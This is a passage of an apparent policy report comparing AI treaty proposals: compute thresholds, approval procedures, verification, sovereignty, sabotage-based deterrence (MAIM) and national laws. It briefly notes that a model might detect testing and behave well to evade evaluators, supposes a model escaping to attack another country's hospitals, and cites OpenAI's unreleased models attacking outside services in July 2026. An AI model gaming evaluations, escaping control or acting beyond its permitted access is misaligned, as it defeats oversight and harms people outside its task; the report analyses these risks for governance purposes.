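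The book treaty would be fairer to a country like Brazil, which could at least stand for election to the council. But it is hard to imagine the United States joining a body in which eight other governments could decide how much computing power American companies may use. The MIRI paper's version is less fair but more likely to be accepted by the two governments whose consent matters most.

### One run under six proposals

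Other recent proposals draw the line in quite different places. Consider a developer that uses 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about 1.5 times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four of the proposals below, and Scholefield and colleagues describe the other two.

| Proposal | Oversight or licence above | Prohibition above | The 90-day run |
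|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Unlawful without an exception |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | No separate level | 10^25 FLOP | Unlawful |
| Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation | 10^23 FLOP, and only in a joint international laboratory | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Unlawful even for the joint laboratory |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Lawful with a licence |
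| Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Lawful with a licence |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A threshold that the treaty would set | No fixed amount | Lawful unless the institutes pause it |

The run would pass the MIRI limit on its third day and the 10^25 limit after 29 days. A government that had joined the MIRI treaty would therefore have to stop the run very early.

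*A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and three co-authors, is far more permissive than Miotti's 2023 draft treaty, which regulated training from 10^21 FLOP. But it also prohibits computing speeds above 10^19 FLOP per second. If that rule applies to a cluster's peak speed, 10,000 H100s fall just below the limit, at 9.89 × 10^18, and another 112 chips would exceed it. A cluster this size would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the speed limit is what constrains a run of ordinary length, and it allows little more than the run in the example. Anthony Aguirre's plan sets a speed limit ten times higher. Both plans require an authority to approve a run before it starts, and both require the developer to hold a licence.

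*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, proposes a worldwide "pause button" for training runs that exceed agreed limits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the plan has no step in which an authority approves an individual run. It relies partly on licensing chips through their built-in software, so that a chip works only while it has a valid digital licence, and it requires companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers. An authority could use the chip licences to stop many runs at once, but a chip licence does not by itself show whether a particular model is dangerous.

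The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, would use the existing network of AI safety institutes. The other proposals they reviewed set their lowest thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, and any threshold in that range would cover the 90-day run. The developer would then face audits of its model, its information security and its management, but would not have to wait for a permit.

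### Judging a model that does not exist

Belfield wanted developers to submit a safety case before training, which the MIRI draft does not require. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their capabilities, but they write that nobody can confidently predict these before training, so they settle for size and method. That seems the right choice for now, because an official who could not check a developer's forecasts would have to either trust the developer or refuse everyone.

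Officials would still have to judge safety once training had begun. The agency's power to pause a run depends on what counts as "worrisome", a word the draft does not define. Inspectors from two rival governments might well disagree about a model that has become much better at finding software flaws, since each government would want that ability for itself but not for its rival.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty depends much more on such judgements, because its model audit can't begin until there is something to test. The Existential Risk Observatory, the research group behind the proposal, describes it in *New AI safety treaty paper out* as a pause that begins when institutes find that AI's risks, including loss of control, have become unacceptable.

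This would be hard to show. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well but be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti imagines a more persuasive test, a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon, but it could easily take months to organise and run. The developer in the example could finish its 90 days of training before the results arrived.

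Scher and colleagues object to waiting for such evidence. Once a model exists that can cause a catastrophe or do much of AI research by itself, governments would need not only limits on training but also more invasive measures to control how people run models. They would therefore rather set the limit too low than too high.

The conditional approach gives up much less if dangerous models are still far off, and it could start sooner because several institutes already test models. But it works only if testers recognise the danger in time, and they could all miss it if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves well as a result. The current network would also probably have to admit China, which is outside it, because China seems very unlikely to accept pauses ordered by other countries' institutes.

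### Whether FLOP measures danger

All six proposals use computation at least as a first filter. Scholefield and colleagues also review alternatives. The campaign group PauseAI would also consider a model's number of parameters and whether its developers expect it to exceed GPT-4, though the group admits that capabilities are hard to predict. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers on compute policy, think training compute is easier to monitor than the number of parameters, and see no standard way to measure the quality of data. A proposed framework convention by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others instead relies on "tolerable" and "unacceptable" levels of risk, which are closer to what governments care about but which an inspector cannot measure.

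The main problem with a limit set in FLOP is that the same amount of computation produces more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in slightly more than three years, a run just under their 10^24 limit would produce a model as capable as the one from the 3.1 × 10^25 run in the example. At the tenfold yearly rate that IFP considers possible, this would take about 18 months. Progress can also be sudden. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

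The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed generally provide for revising the limit, and Heim and Koessler suggest doing so as often as every couple of months. Frequent revision would keep the limit accurate, but each reduction would make hidden clusters a bigger problem.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would slow the underlying progress by prohibiting or controlling research on much more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training spread across many sites and on better AI chips. They expect that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. The whitelist would also help, because an unfamiliar method in a declared run would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. They say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative, since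 limiting only computation would let capabilities keep growing through better algorithms.

The whitelist of training methods makes the FLOP limit more durable, but it could also slow the research that is supposed to make the treaty unnecessary. If a technique for making models more honest is also a new way of training them, nobody could use it in a run above 10^22 FLOP until the agency added it to the whitelist. The agency would have to separate methods that improve safety from those that improve capability, and many methods do both.

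### Delay and secrecy

The MIRI paper sets no deadline for approving a run. In the book treaty, Article IV counts 30 days without a response as approval, much like the Seabed Authority's rule that a mining plan passes if the Council does not decide in time. But the agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs longer, so the rule protects developers if their application is lost but does little to prevent a slow review. A government can appeal a delay to the agency's director or the council.

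Even a 30-day wait is long for runs of this size. A cluster of 1,000 H100s performs 10^22 FLOP in about seven hours and 10^24 in 29 days, so a researcher might wait a month to run an experiment that takes a working day. The pre-approved changes would help with small adjustments, and the agency could also presume approval for whole categories of harmless work. But researchers usually choose each experiment after seeing the last result, and a month's wait each time would discourage many of them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would impose costs on industry and give up some beneficial capabilities.

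Companies would probably worry even more about secrets. Supervision and access logs make it harder for inspectors to copy files, but don't stop them from remembering ideas. The MIRI agency would also share information about declared runs with the American and Chinese governments, so that each could check compliance for itself. Under the book treaty, the agency would keep such information to itself unless it found a violation. That is better for companies, but governments would have to trust the agency's staff.

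Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. The damage might be limited, because the declared runs would be well below today's frontier and could use only techniques that the agency had already approved. Valuable training data, such as medical records, might need more protection than the code. Secrets would be much harder to protect if a treaty licensed runs between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, because the applications could contain a leading company's best methods, which inspectors could leak.

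### A ban with exceptions or a licence

The agency may authorise exceptions to the MIRI ban for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and these can include runs above 10^24 FLOP. A company that wanted to spend 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP on a model for reading medical scans could therefore submit its plans, accept monitoring and perhaps get permission. For the company, this would be much like applying for a licence under *A Narrow Path* or Aguirre's plan.

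The difference would be clearer for a general-purpose chatbot, whose developer might get a licence by showing that it had good security and a careful testing plan. Under the MIRI draft, neither would help, because the exceptions are for specific activities that the Director-General considers safe.

Some products would be hard to classify. A large language model trained mostly on medical texts could help doctors, but it might also learn to write software and make plans. If the agency accepted it as medical technology, other developers would soon find a medical use for their own models, and the ban would gradually become a licensing system. If the agency refused it, doctors would lose a useful product because of abilities that nobody had shown to be dangerous. A list of permitted activities would not settle such cases, so the agency would need to test whether the finished model could do much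 more than its stated purpose required.

The drafts also differ in how many governments must agree to an exception. The book treaty requires the votes of at least ten council members if all 15 take part. Under the MIRI paper, the agency can grant an exception unless the United States or China objects. Exceptions might then be fairly easy to get while both governments are relaxed about AI, but might stop altogether when relations between them are bad.

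Still, the default has some practical effect. A licensing office has to give reasons each time it refuses a company that has already bought the chips, while an agency that administers a ban can cite the rule. Officials who are uncertain or under pressure from a powerful company will probably approve fewer large runs under a ban, even if both systems require the same documents.

### What would end the pause

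Under the MIRI draft, an order to stop a single run lasts until the agency considers the run safe, but the general halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt once researchers had a several-year record of solving problems in alignment (making AI pursue its designers' intentions) and experts agreed that the methods would work for superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to continue development cautiously. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

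These conditions are sensible but hard to measure. MIRI's summary mentions a review conference every three years, but fundamental changes need consensus on the council, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place. A government that was behind when the treaty began might have good reason to keep it. If the halt had a fixed first term, after which a separate body had to publish specific conditions for resuming training, governments would at least have to explain why they wanted to extend the halt.

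Critics of a long halt expect AI systems to do much of the alignment research, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and may not be trustworthy enough to be given it. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of, for example, five years might reduce the risk substantially. But they argue for planning a longer one because nobody knows how hard the problem is, and governments could always end a long halt early. This argument is reasonable if the treaty is easy to end, but the consensus rule makes that doubtful.

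Both governments would first have to want a halt. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) argue that they should, because mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each country. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they maintain that states can constrain both development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Constraining deployment would address a gap in the MIRI draft, which focuses on training and would miss a model that became more capable by computing for longer each time someone used it.

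Whether a government has good reason to hold back depends on what it expects to gain by racing. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the MIRI treaty, argues that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner along with everyone else. Leaders who believed this would have little reason to cheat. But leaders who thought their own scientists could control such a system would expect to gain a great deal by building it, and no approval procedure would change that belief.

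MIRI's summary sketches how governments could adopt the agreement in stages. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each started to track its own chips. They would then set up secure communication channels and notify each other before major training runs. Negotiations on verifiable limits would come later, along with joint tests of verification methods. Advance notice would not stop a run, but each government could check the other's notices against its own intelligence to learn how far to trust them before it let foreign inspectors decide which runs could start.

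## Sovereignty and enforcement: the legal and strategic dispute, 2025 and 2026

A foreign inspector who can stop a training run has a power that normally belongs only to a country's own government, though the government can grant it by treaty. Most of the legal difficulties concern governments that refuse to grant this power, or that grant it and later change their minds. The strategic dispute is about what other states could do in those cases. Some proposals, such as wrecking a rival's data centre, are probably unlawful as well as dangerous.

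### Consent and the Security Council

Under international law, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not accepted it. If the United States, China and a hundred other countries banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a country that stayed out could still lawfully start one. The members could refuse to sell it chips, but they could not outlaw the chips it already had. The first article of the MIRI draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, but for a country outside the treaty it would be a warning without legal force.

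The gap would matter fairly soon. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both paused, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is a special difficulty because few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

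The UN Security Council can impose obligations on states that have not agreed to a treaty. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can decide that a situation threatens international peace and then order every UN member to act. In 2004 it used this power to require all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. A similar resolution could require every country to register large chip clusters and license large training runs. It would override conflicting treaties and still bind a state that left an AI treaty.

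Such a resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The Council could therefore extend a Chinese-American agreement to the rest of the world if the other three permanent members did not veto this. But it could not enforce the agreement against the United States or China, the two countries that matter most, or against a close ally that either chose to protect. No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly can only recommend such measures.

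### Inspectors, senators and states without a vote

A government that signs a treaty may still limit its obligations through domestic law. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but the American law that implements the convention allows the president to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. If the owner of a private site objects, American officials must get a warrant. Governments would be tempted to write the same exceptions into laws implementing an AI treaty, because one data centre may work for a bank and an intelligence agency on the same day. The MIRI draft would have members keep AI chips apart from other computers, which would help to protect unrelated secrets but not secret AI work.

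American ratification would be difficult. A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting, which means 67 if all 100 take part. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, although the United States had already stopped testing. A president could instead seek an agreement that needs only a majority in both houses of Congress. The president could also sign one without Congress, but a later president could easily abandon it.

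A treaty on AI also has to change often, which raises the problem of delegation. Under the MIRI draft, an amendment takes effect for every member once the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, agrees on it. The American delegate could therefore accept obligations that the Senate had never seen, and American courts might not enforce them. In 2006 a federal appeals court declined to treat later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members as binding American law, partly because it doubted that Congress could hand lawmaking to an international body. Congress could avoid the problem by authorising an American regulator to adopt each new limit. Otherwise it would have to pass a law each time, and it would have very little time to do so for urgent changes, which the Council must confirm within 30 days.

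Governments would also have to deal with the owners of the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could take private chips for public use and compensate the companies, as it does when it takes land for a road. At 2025 prices, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would cost roughly $3.1 billion. A government could afford that, but would find it hard to justify unless it was convinced of the danger.

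Countries without frontier developers complain instead that they have little say over risks they share. A pandemic that began with an AI-designed virus would reach Kenya whether or not Kenya had a say in training the model. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council may invite other members to its debates, but they cannot vote. They can propose amendments, but the Council can ignore them. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, compares four designs for an AI organisation and prefers one run by governments, with experts and civil society taking part. It argues that no single state can effectively regulate a technology that works across borders.

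Giving every government a vote would be fairer, but would make American and Chinese membership less likely. Negotiators might accept a more modest right for any member to see the evidence behind an approval and demand written reasons. The two leading countries would give up some secrecy but keep their control.

### The neighbour's sovereignty

Training a model can intrude on another country's sovereignty, although these objections treat only inspection as an intrusion and regard training as a domestic matter. If a model trained in country A can escape and attack hospitals in country B, A's freedom to train deprives B of a decision that affects its own people. Scholefield and colleagues give this as one reason for international agreements, since no border can contain the harm. The attack by OpenAI's unreleased models on outside services in July 2026 was a small example.

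*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) presents technology executives' warnings as grounds for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh was the US State Department's legal adviser under President Obama. Such efforts could build on existing law. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines, and that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. Later decisions, mostly in environmental cases, developed a duty to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm across borders.

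The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, described in 2001 what such care should involve. Its articles on hazardous activities ask a government to:

- require its own prior authorisation for the activity
- base that decision on an assessment of the possible harm to other countries
- notify the countries at risk, and wait up to six months for their reply before deciding
- consult them about preventive measures if they ask

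This closely resembles a licence for frontier training. However, the articles are not a treaty, and they cover only harm from an activity's physical consequences. A chemical leak qualifies, but a cyberattack by an escaped model might not. The affected country can ask for consultations but cannot forbid the activity. The duty of care is also vague, so a government that thinks a training run is harmless will conclude that it has nothing to prevent.

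A new treaty could remove much of this vagueness by stating the size of training run that requires an assessment, what the assessment must contain, and how many days a neighbour has to reply. A six-month reply period would be longer than many training runs. The treaty could also say that damage to computer systems counts as harm. None of this would require an international licensing body, so such a treaty seems a more realistic first step than the MIRI draft.

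The Albanian case also limits what a threatened state may do. After the explosions, the British navy swept the mines from Albanian waters without permission, partly to collect evidence. The court ruled that this had violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania was responsible for the deaths. The neighbour's interest in safety therefore supports a right to information and care from the country hosting the training, but does not by itself give the neighbour a right to enter or destroy the data centre.

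### From suspension to force

Treaty drafters usually arrange penalties in order of severity, but which penalties are lawful depends on whether the target has broken a promise or never made one. A state injured by a breach may respond with countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that the breach excuses. They must be proportionate and must not involve force. A country outside the treaty has not breached it, so countermeasures against that country are generally unavailable unless it has violated some other rule.

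| Measure | Against a member that broke the treaty | Against a state that never joined |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending votes, benefits or pending approvals | Lawful if the treaty provides for it | Nothing to suspend |
| Refusing to sell chips | Lawful | Usually lawful, subject to trade agreements |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Usually lawful | Often lawful, and compulsory for all states if the Security Council orders them |
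| Sabotage, for example by cyberattack | Disputed, and unlawful if the damage amounts to force | Probably unlawful |
| Military force | Unlawful without Council approval or a valid claim of self-defence | The same |

The early steps are the easiest to justify, but they work slowly. Losing a vote would not trouble a government that expected to dominate the world within a year. Refusing to sell a country chips affects next year's training run but leaves it with the chips it already has. Financial sanctions can badly damage a small economy, but few countries could afford to impose them, or the trade penalties that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, on the United States or China. Sabotage and force could stop a run within hours, but they carry the greatest risk of war.

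### When compliance pays

A simple model gives a rough idea of how good inspection and punishment have to be. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats and nobody finds out, and loses L if inspectors catch it. If p is the probability of detection, the expected value of cheating is (1 − p)G − pL. Keeping the agreement is worth 0, so compliance pays when:

pL ≥ (1 − p)G

With G = 10 and L = 30, p must be at least 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 0.25. Inspectors could miss three out of four violations and still deter a state that calculated this way. Cankaya's rule for verification equipment, described earlier, is stricter because it assumes a cheat keeps the gain even after detection, whereas this calculation assumes inspectors stop the run in time.

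The minimum value of p depends heavily on whether anyone imposes the penalty. If the state expects its allies to block sanctions half the time, its expected loss falls to 15 and p must be at least 0.4. For a permanent member of the Security Council, the Council adds nothing to L.

The model also leaves out time. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of discovering a secret training run each month, their chance over three months is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27 per cent, which is just enough to deter cheating. If better methods shorten the run to two months, the chance falls to 19 per cent, which is too low. Other states can still punish the violator if they discover the run after it ends, but by then the violator may have the trained AI model.

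Inspectors can also wrongly accuse an honest state. If an honest state has a 5 per cent chance of suffering the same loss of 30, its expected loss is 1.5, and p has to rise to about 0.29. If the false-alarm rate is 25 per cent, p has to rise to 0.44. A more severe penalty deters cheating better, but it also makes membership riskier for honest states.

An extremely large gain is the hardest case. With G = 1,000 and L still 30, p would have to exceed 0.97, which no method described so far could guarantee for hidden clusters. If success made a state too powerful to punish, raising the later penalty would not deter it. States that believe this tend to conclude that they must stop a dangerous project before it finishes, and both the MIRI draft and the theory of deterrence by sabotage are based on that conclusion.

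### Accusation and punishment in the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, a government that suspects another member of a violation notifies that member, the agency's Director-General and the Executive Council. The accused government must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council to investigate or to call a challenge inspection. The accused must then grant access within 24 hours. During that time, officials from another member may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave it. This is much faster than the chemical weapons procedure, though it still leaves time to delete files.

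If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", the draft's term for sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. But the Council acts by consensus, and the draft does not require an accused member to abstain. Neither the United States nor China is likely to vote for an inspection of its own secret site or for a finding against itself. The procedure could deal with a violation by Brazil in a few days, but between the United States and China, the two governments that matter most, it would mainly be a way to make formal complaints.

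Scher and colleagues seem to expect this, because they rely on each of the two governments to gather its own intelligence. The agency must pass both governments everything it learns, and members promise not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide activities from them. The draft also lets any member take Protective Actions on its own judgement if it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is breaking the limits in order to develop superintelligence. The draft presumes that intention, so the evidence need only show that an unauthorised run above the limits is taking place.

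The draft sets conditions on this power. Outside emergencies, a government should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Any action it takes must be necessary and proportionate, and may not include annexing territory or trying to change the other country's government. The government must publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but here too the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

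### A strike on a data centre and the UN Charter

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, with two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and Article 51 allows a state to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues cite Article 51 and argue that superintelligence could arrive so fast that self-defence may have to be pre-emptive.

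Many governments accept that a state may use force in self-defence if an attack is about to begin. Training a model falls far short of that, because it is not an armed attack, the developer may not intend one, and the model may turn out to be harmless. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. An unfinished AI model would probably be an even weaker basis for the same claim, because nobody can predict what it will be able to do.

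Scher and colleagues also mention the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the Stuxnet computer virus that destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. They caution that a precedent shows a measure is feasible, not that it will work. A precedent also does not show that the measure is lawful. Their reference to Chapter VII does not help a government that acts alone, because Chapter VII gives powers to the Security Council.

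Members might answer that they agreed to Protective Actions when they signed. There is some precedent in the African Union's founding treaty of 2000, which lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, but only after a decision by its assembly of leaders. Under the MIRI draft, one government could decide alone. Lawyers also regard the ban on aggression as a rule that states cannot set aside by treaty, so a court might ignore the clause. A country that never joined has not agreed to Protective Actions, so the only legal basis for a strike on it would be the doubtful claim of self-defence.

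Scher and colleagues defend the clause by arguing that governments would consider such attacks whether or not a treaty mentioned them, and that clear rules strengthen deterrence and make abuse harder. The conditions might restrain a government that wanted to look law-abiding. But the clause would also help a government disguise an attempt to cripple a rival's technology industry as enforcement. A narrower treaty could allow members to suspend a violator, impose sanctions and refuse to supply chips, while leaving the use of force to the Security Council and the existing law of self-defence. That would weaken deterrence somewhat, though the main members might threaten each other privately in any case.

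### Leaving after 12 months

Any member may leave MIRI's draft treaty if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea left in 2003. A frontier training run takes only a few months, so notice alone would not prevent a race. The draft therefore also requires a departing country, before it leaves, to send its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips to a place the Executive Council approves, or to make them permanently inoperable.

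This would strongly deter most countries from leaving, as intended. It might also discourage them from joining, since a government that signed could never again be independent in AI without risking an attack. The draft explicitly keeps countries that have left subject to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues point out that the UN imposed sanctions on North Korea after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the Security Council decided on those sanctions, so they are a precedent for the Council's authority over former treaty members and not for the authority of the remaining members.

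The rule would work worst if the United States or China left. During the notice period the departing country would still have its seat on the Executive Council, so it could refuse to approve any place for its chips. It could also keep the chips in breach of the rule. Leaving would not excuse the breach, but the other countries could do little about it except impose sanctions or threaten force.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that their draft leaves out. Each country could have a switch to permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. Chips could need regular digital licences from several governments, or states could put their main data centres in third countries that could seize them. These methods would work without a vote. But by 2026 many ordinary businesses relied on AI, and a switch that could disable all of it would attract hackers and could be used for blackmail.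 Licences that several governments must renew look safer because the effect would be gradual and, if only a majority had to agree, no single government could stop the chips.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists think states would restrain each other even without a treaty. The idea of attacking data centres was already familiar. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike to uphold a moratorium, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recalls. In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) turned the threat into a theory of deterrence that needs no prior agreement. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.)

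Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. The theory is that if one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might start by quietly spoiling training runs and end by destroying AI infrastructure. Since each state would expect sabotage, none would make the attempt. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* identifies data centres and their power supply as the likely targets.

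*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers such a regime a possible default if governments agree on nothing. It cites the sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyberattacks on North Korea's as earlier examples. It also says the regime would be stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can stop it. Most of the criticism concerns one of these two conditions.

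Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than the theory assumes. A government might strike too early because of poor intelligence, or be surprised by a sudden advance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, and that their proposals for inspections and regular talks would reduce them. The reply is partly right, because spies would watch AI projects under any policy. But a mistake does more harm if the policy is for governments to act on what they see.

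Critics also doubt that governments would know when to act. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion" as the equivalent for AI, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that this could take only days or weeks, which may be too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months or years, and that states could agree on earlier limits if it proved faster.

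They add that a red line can be somewhat vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and courts apply words like "reasonable" every day. The comparison with courts is not very reassuring, because a judge decides what was reasonable, while here each government would judge its rival. Companies also automate research gradually, so there may be no particular day on which a project crosses the line, and a project in which people still approve each experiment might look autonomous from abroad.

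The dispute about stopping a project is sharper. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether even a credible threat would deter. A state loses its programme whether it gives it up or suffers sabotage, they argue, so it might as well try. For example, suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and sabotage would succeed 80 per cent of the time. Trying has an expected value of 20 if failure carries no additional loss. To deter the state, failure must carry an additional loss of at least 25, because 0.8 × 25 = 0.2 × 100, and sabotaging the project does not impose that loss by itself.

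Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some state might continue anyway. They argue that the threat would still be useful, because the state would have to spend money protecting its data centres and might choose less provocative methods. They add that if it refused all talks, its rivals would know what they faced. This defends a weaker claim than the original one, because slowing a determined state, though worthwhile, does not amount to the stable stand-off that the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests.

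*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, whose author also worked on the RAND commentary, goes further and argues that the basic threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think today's projects are easy to damage because frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block chip supplies for months or years. Both may be right, since damaging a project is much easier than ending it. Iran's nuclear programme survived Stuxnet, and Israel and the United States still thought it worth bombing 15 years later. An AI project would probably recover faster than Iran's programme did if copies of the model weights survived elsewhere.

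Deterrence that relies on air strikes also faces a legal problem. The UN Charter forbids both using and threatening force, and the International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. The RAND commentary calls the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the coercive act, and that a rival could treat it as an act of war. They expect international norms to change as governments understand the danger. Until norms change, a state that struck first would have to defend a doubtful legal claim to governments that might fear being struck next.

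Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. The MIRI draft instead requires a public statement. Openness seems safer because large training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, and a government that suspected sabotage behind every crash might retaliate for sabotage that never happened.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence because it would slow both sides, but argues that deterrence could become more dangerous over time. Better AI may make networks and buildings much harder to infiltrate. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, a government could stop a rival's project only with missiles, so it would have to choose between accepting the project and starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation. But weak security also lets criminals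 steal the weights, so a state would have to leave its project vulnerable to its main rival while keeping everyone else out.

The RAND researchers prefer to make a rival's success less frightening. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and greater resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops the second idea from the Cold War, when making each side less vulnerable to a first strike reduced the pressure to attack early. If a country could withstand the period in which a rival had better AI, it would have less reason to race or to bomb data centres. In the compliance model, resilience lowers G. With L at 30, reducing G from 1,000 to 100 lowers the necessary chance of detection from 97 to 77 per cent, and reducing it to 10 lowers it to 25 per cent. A country can begin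 this work without anyone's consent, but it helps mainly against a rival that stays in control of its AI. Against a system that escapes everyone's control, resilience offers some protection, but the country still depends on what its neighbours decide to train.

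## National and European rules, and whether one assessment can serve several

For now, only national and European law can limit what those neighbours train. The EU, three American states and China all have rules that cover advanced AI, and none requires permission before training. They differ mostly in what a developer must do before release. The United States has no such federal law, but in June 2026 its government used export rules that predate modern AI to take two models off the market.

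### What each law requires

| Law | Who it covers | Before training | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 FLOP, and others the Commission designates | Notice to the Commission | Risk assessment and documentation | The Commission can test, restrict or withdraw a model |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Nothing | Public safety framework and a report on the model | Incident reports, and fines of up to $1 million per violation |
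| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Nothing | Public safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours, and fines |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Nothing | Similar to California | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| China, measures of 2023 | Public services that could influence opinion | Nothing | Security assessment and an accepted filing | Regulators can suspend the service |

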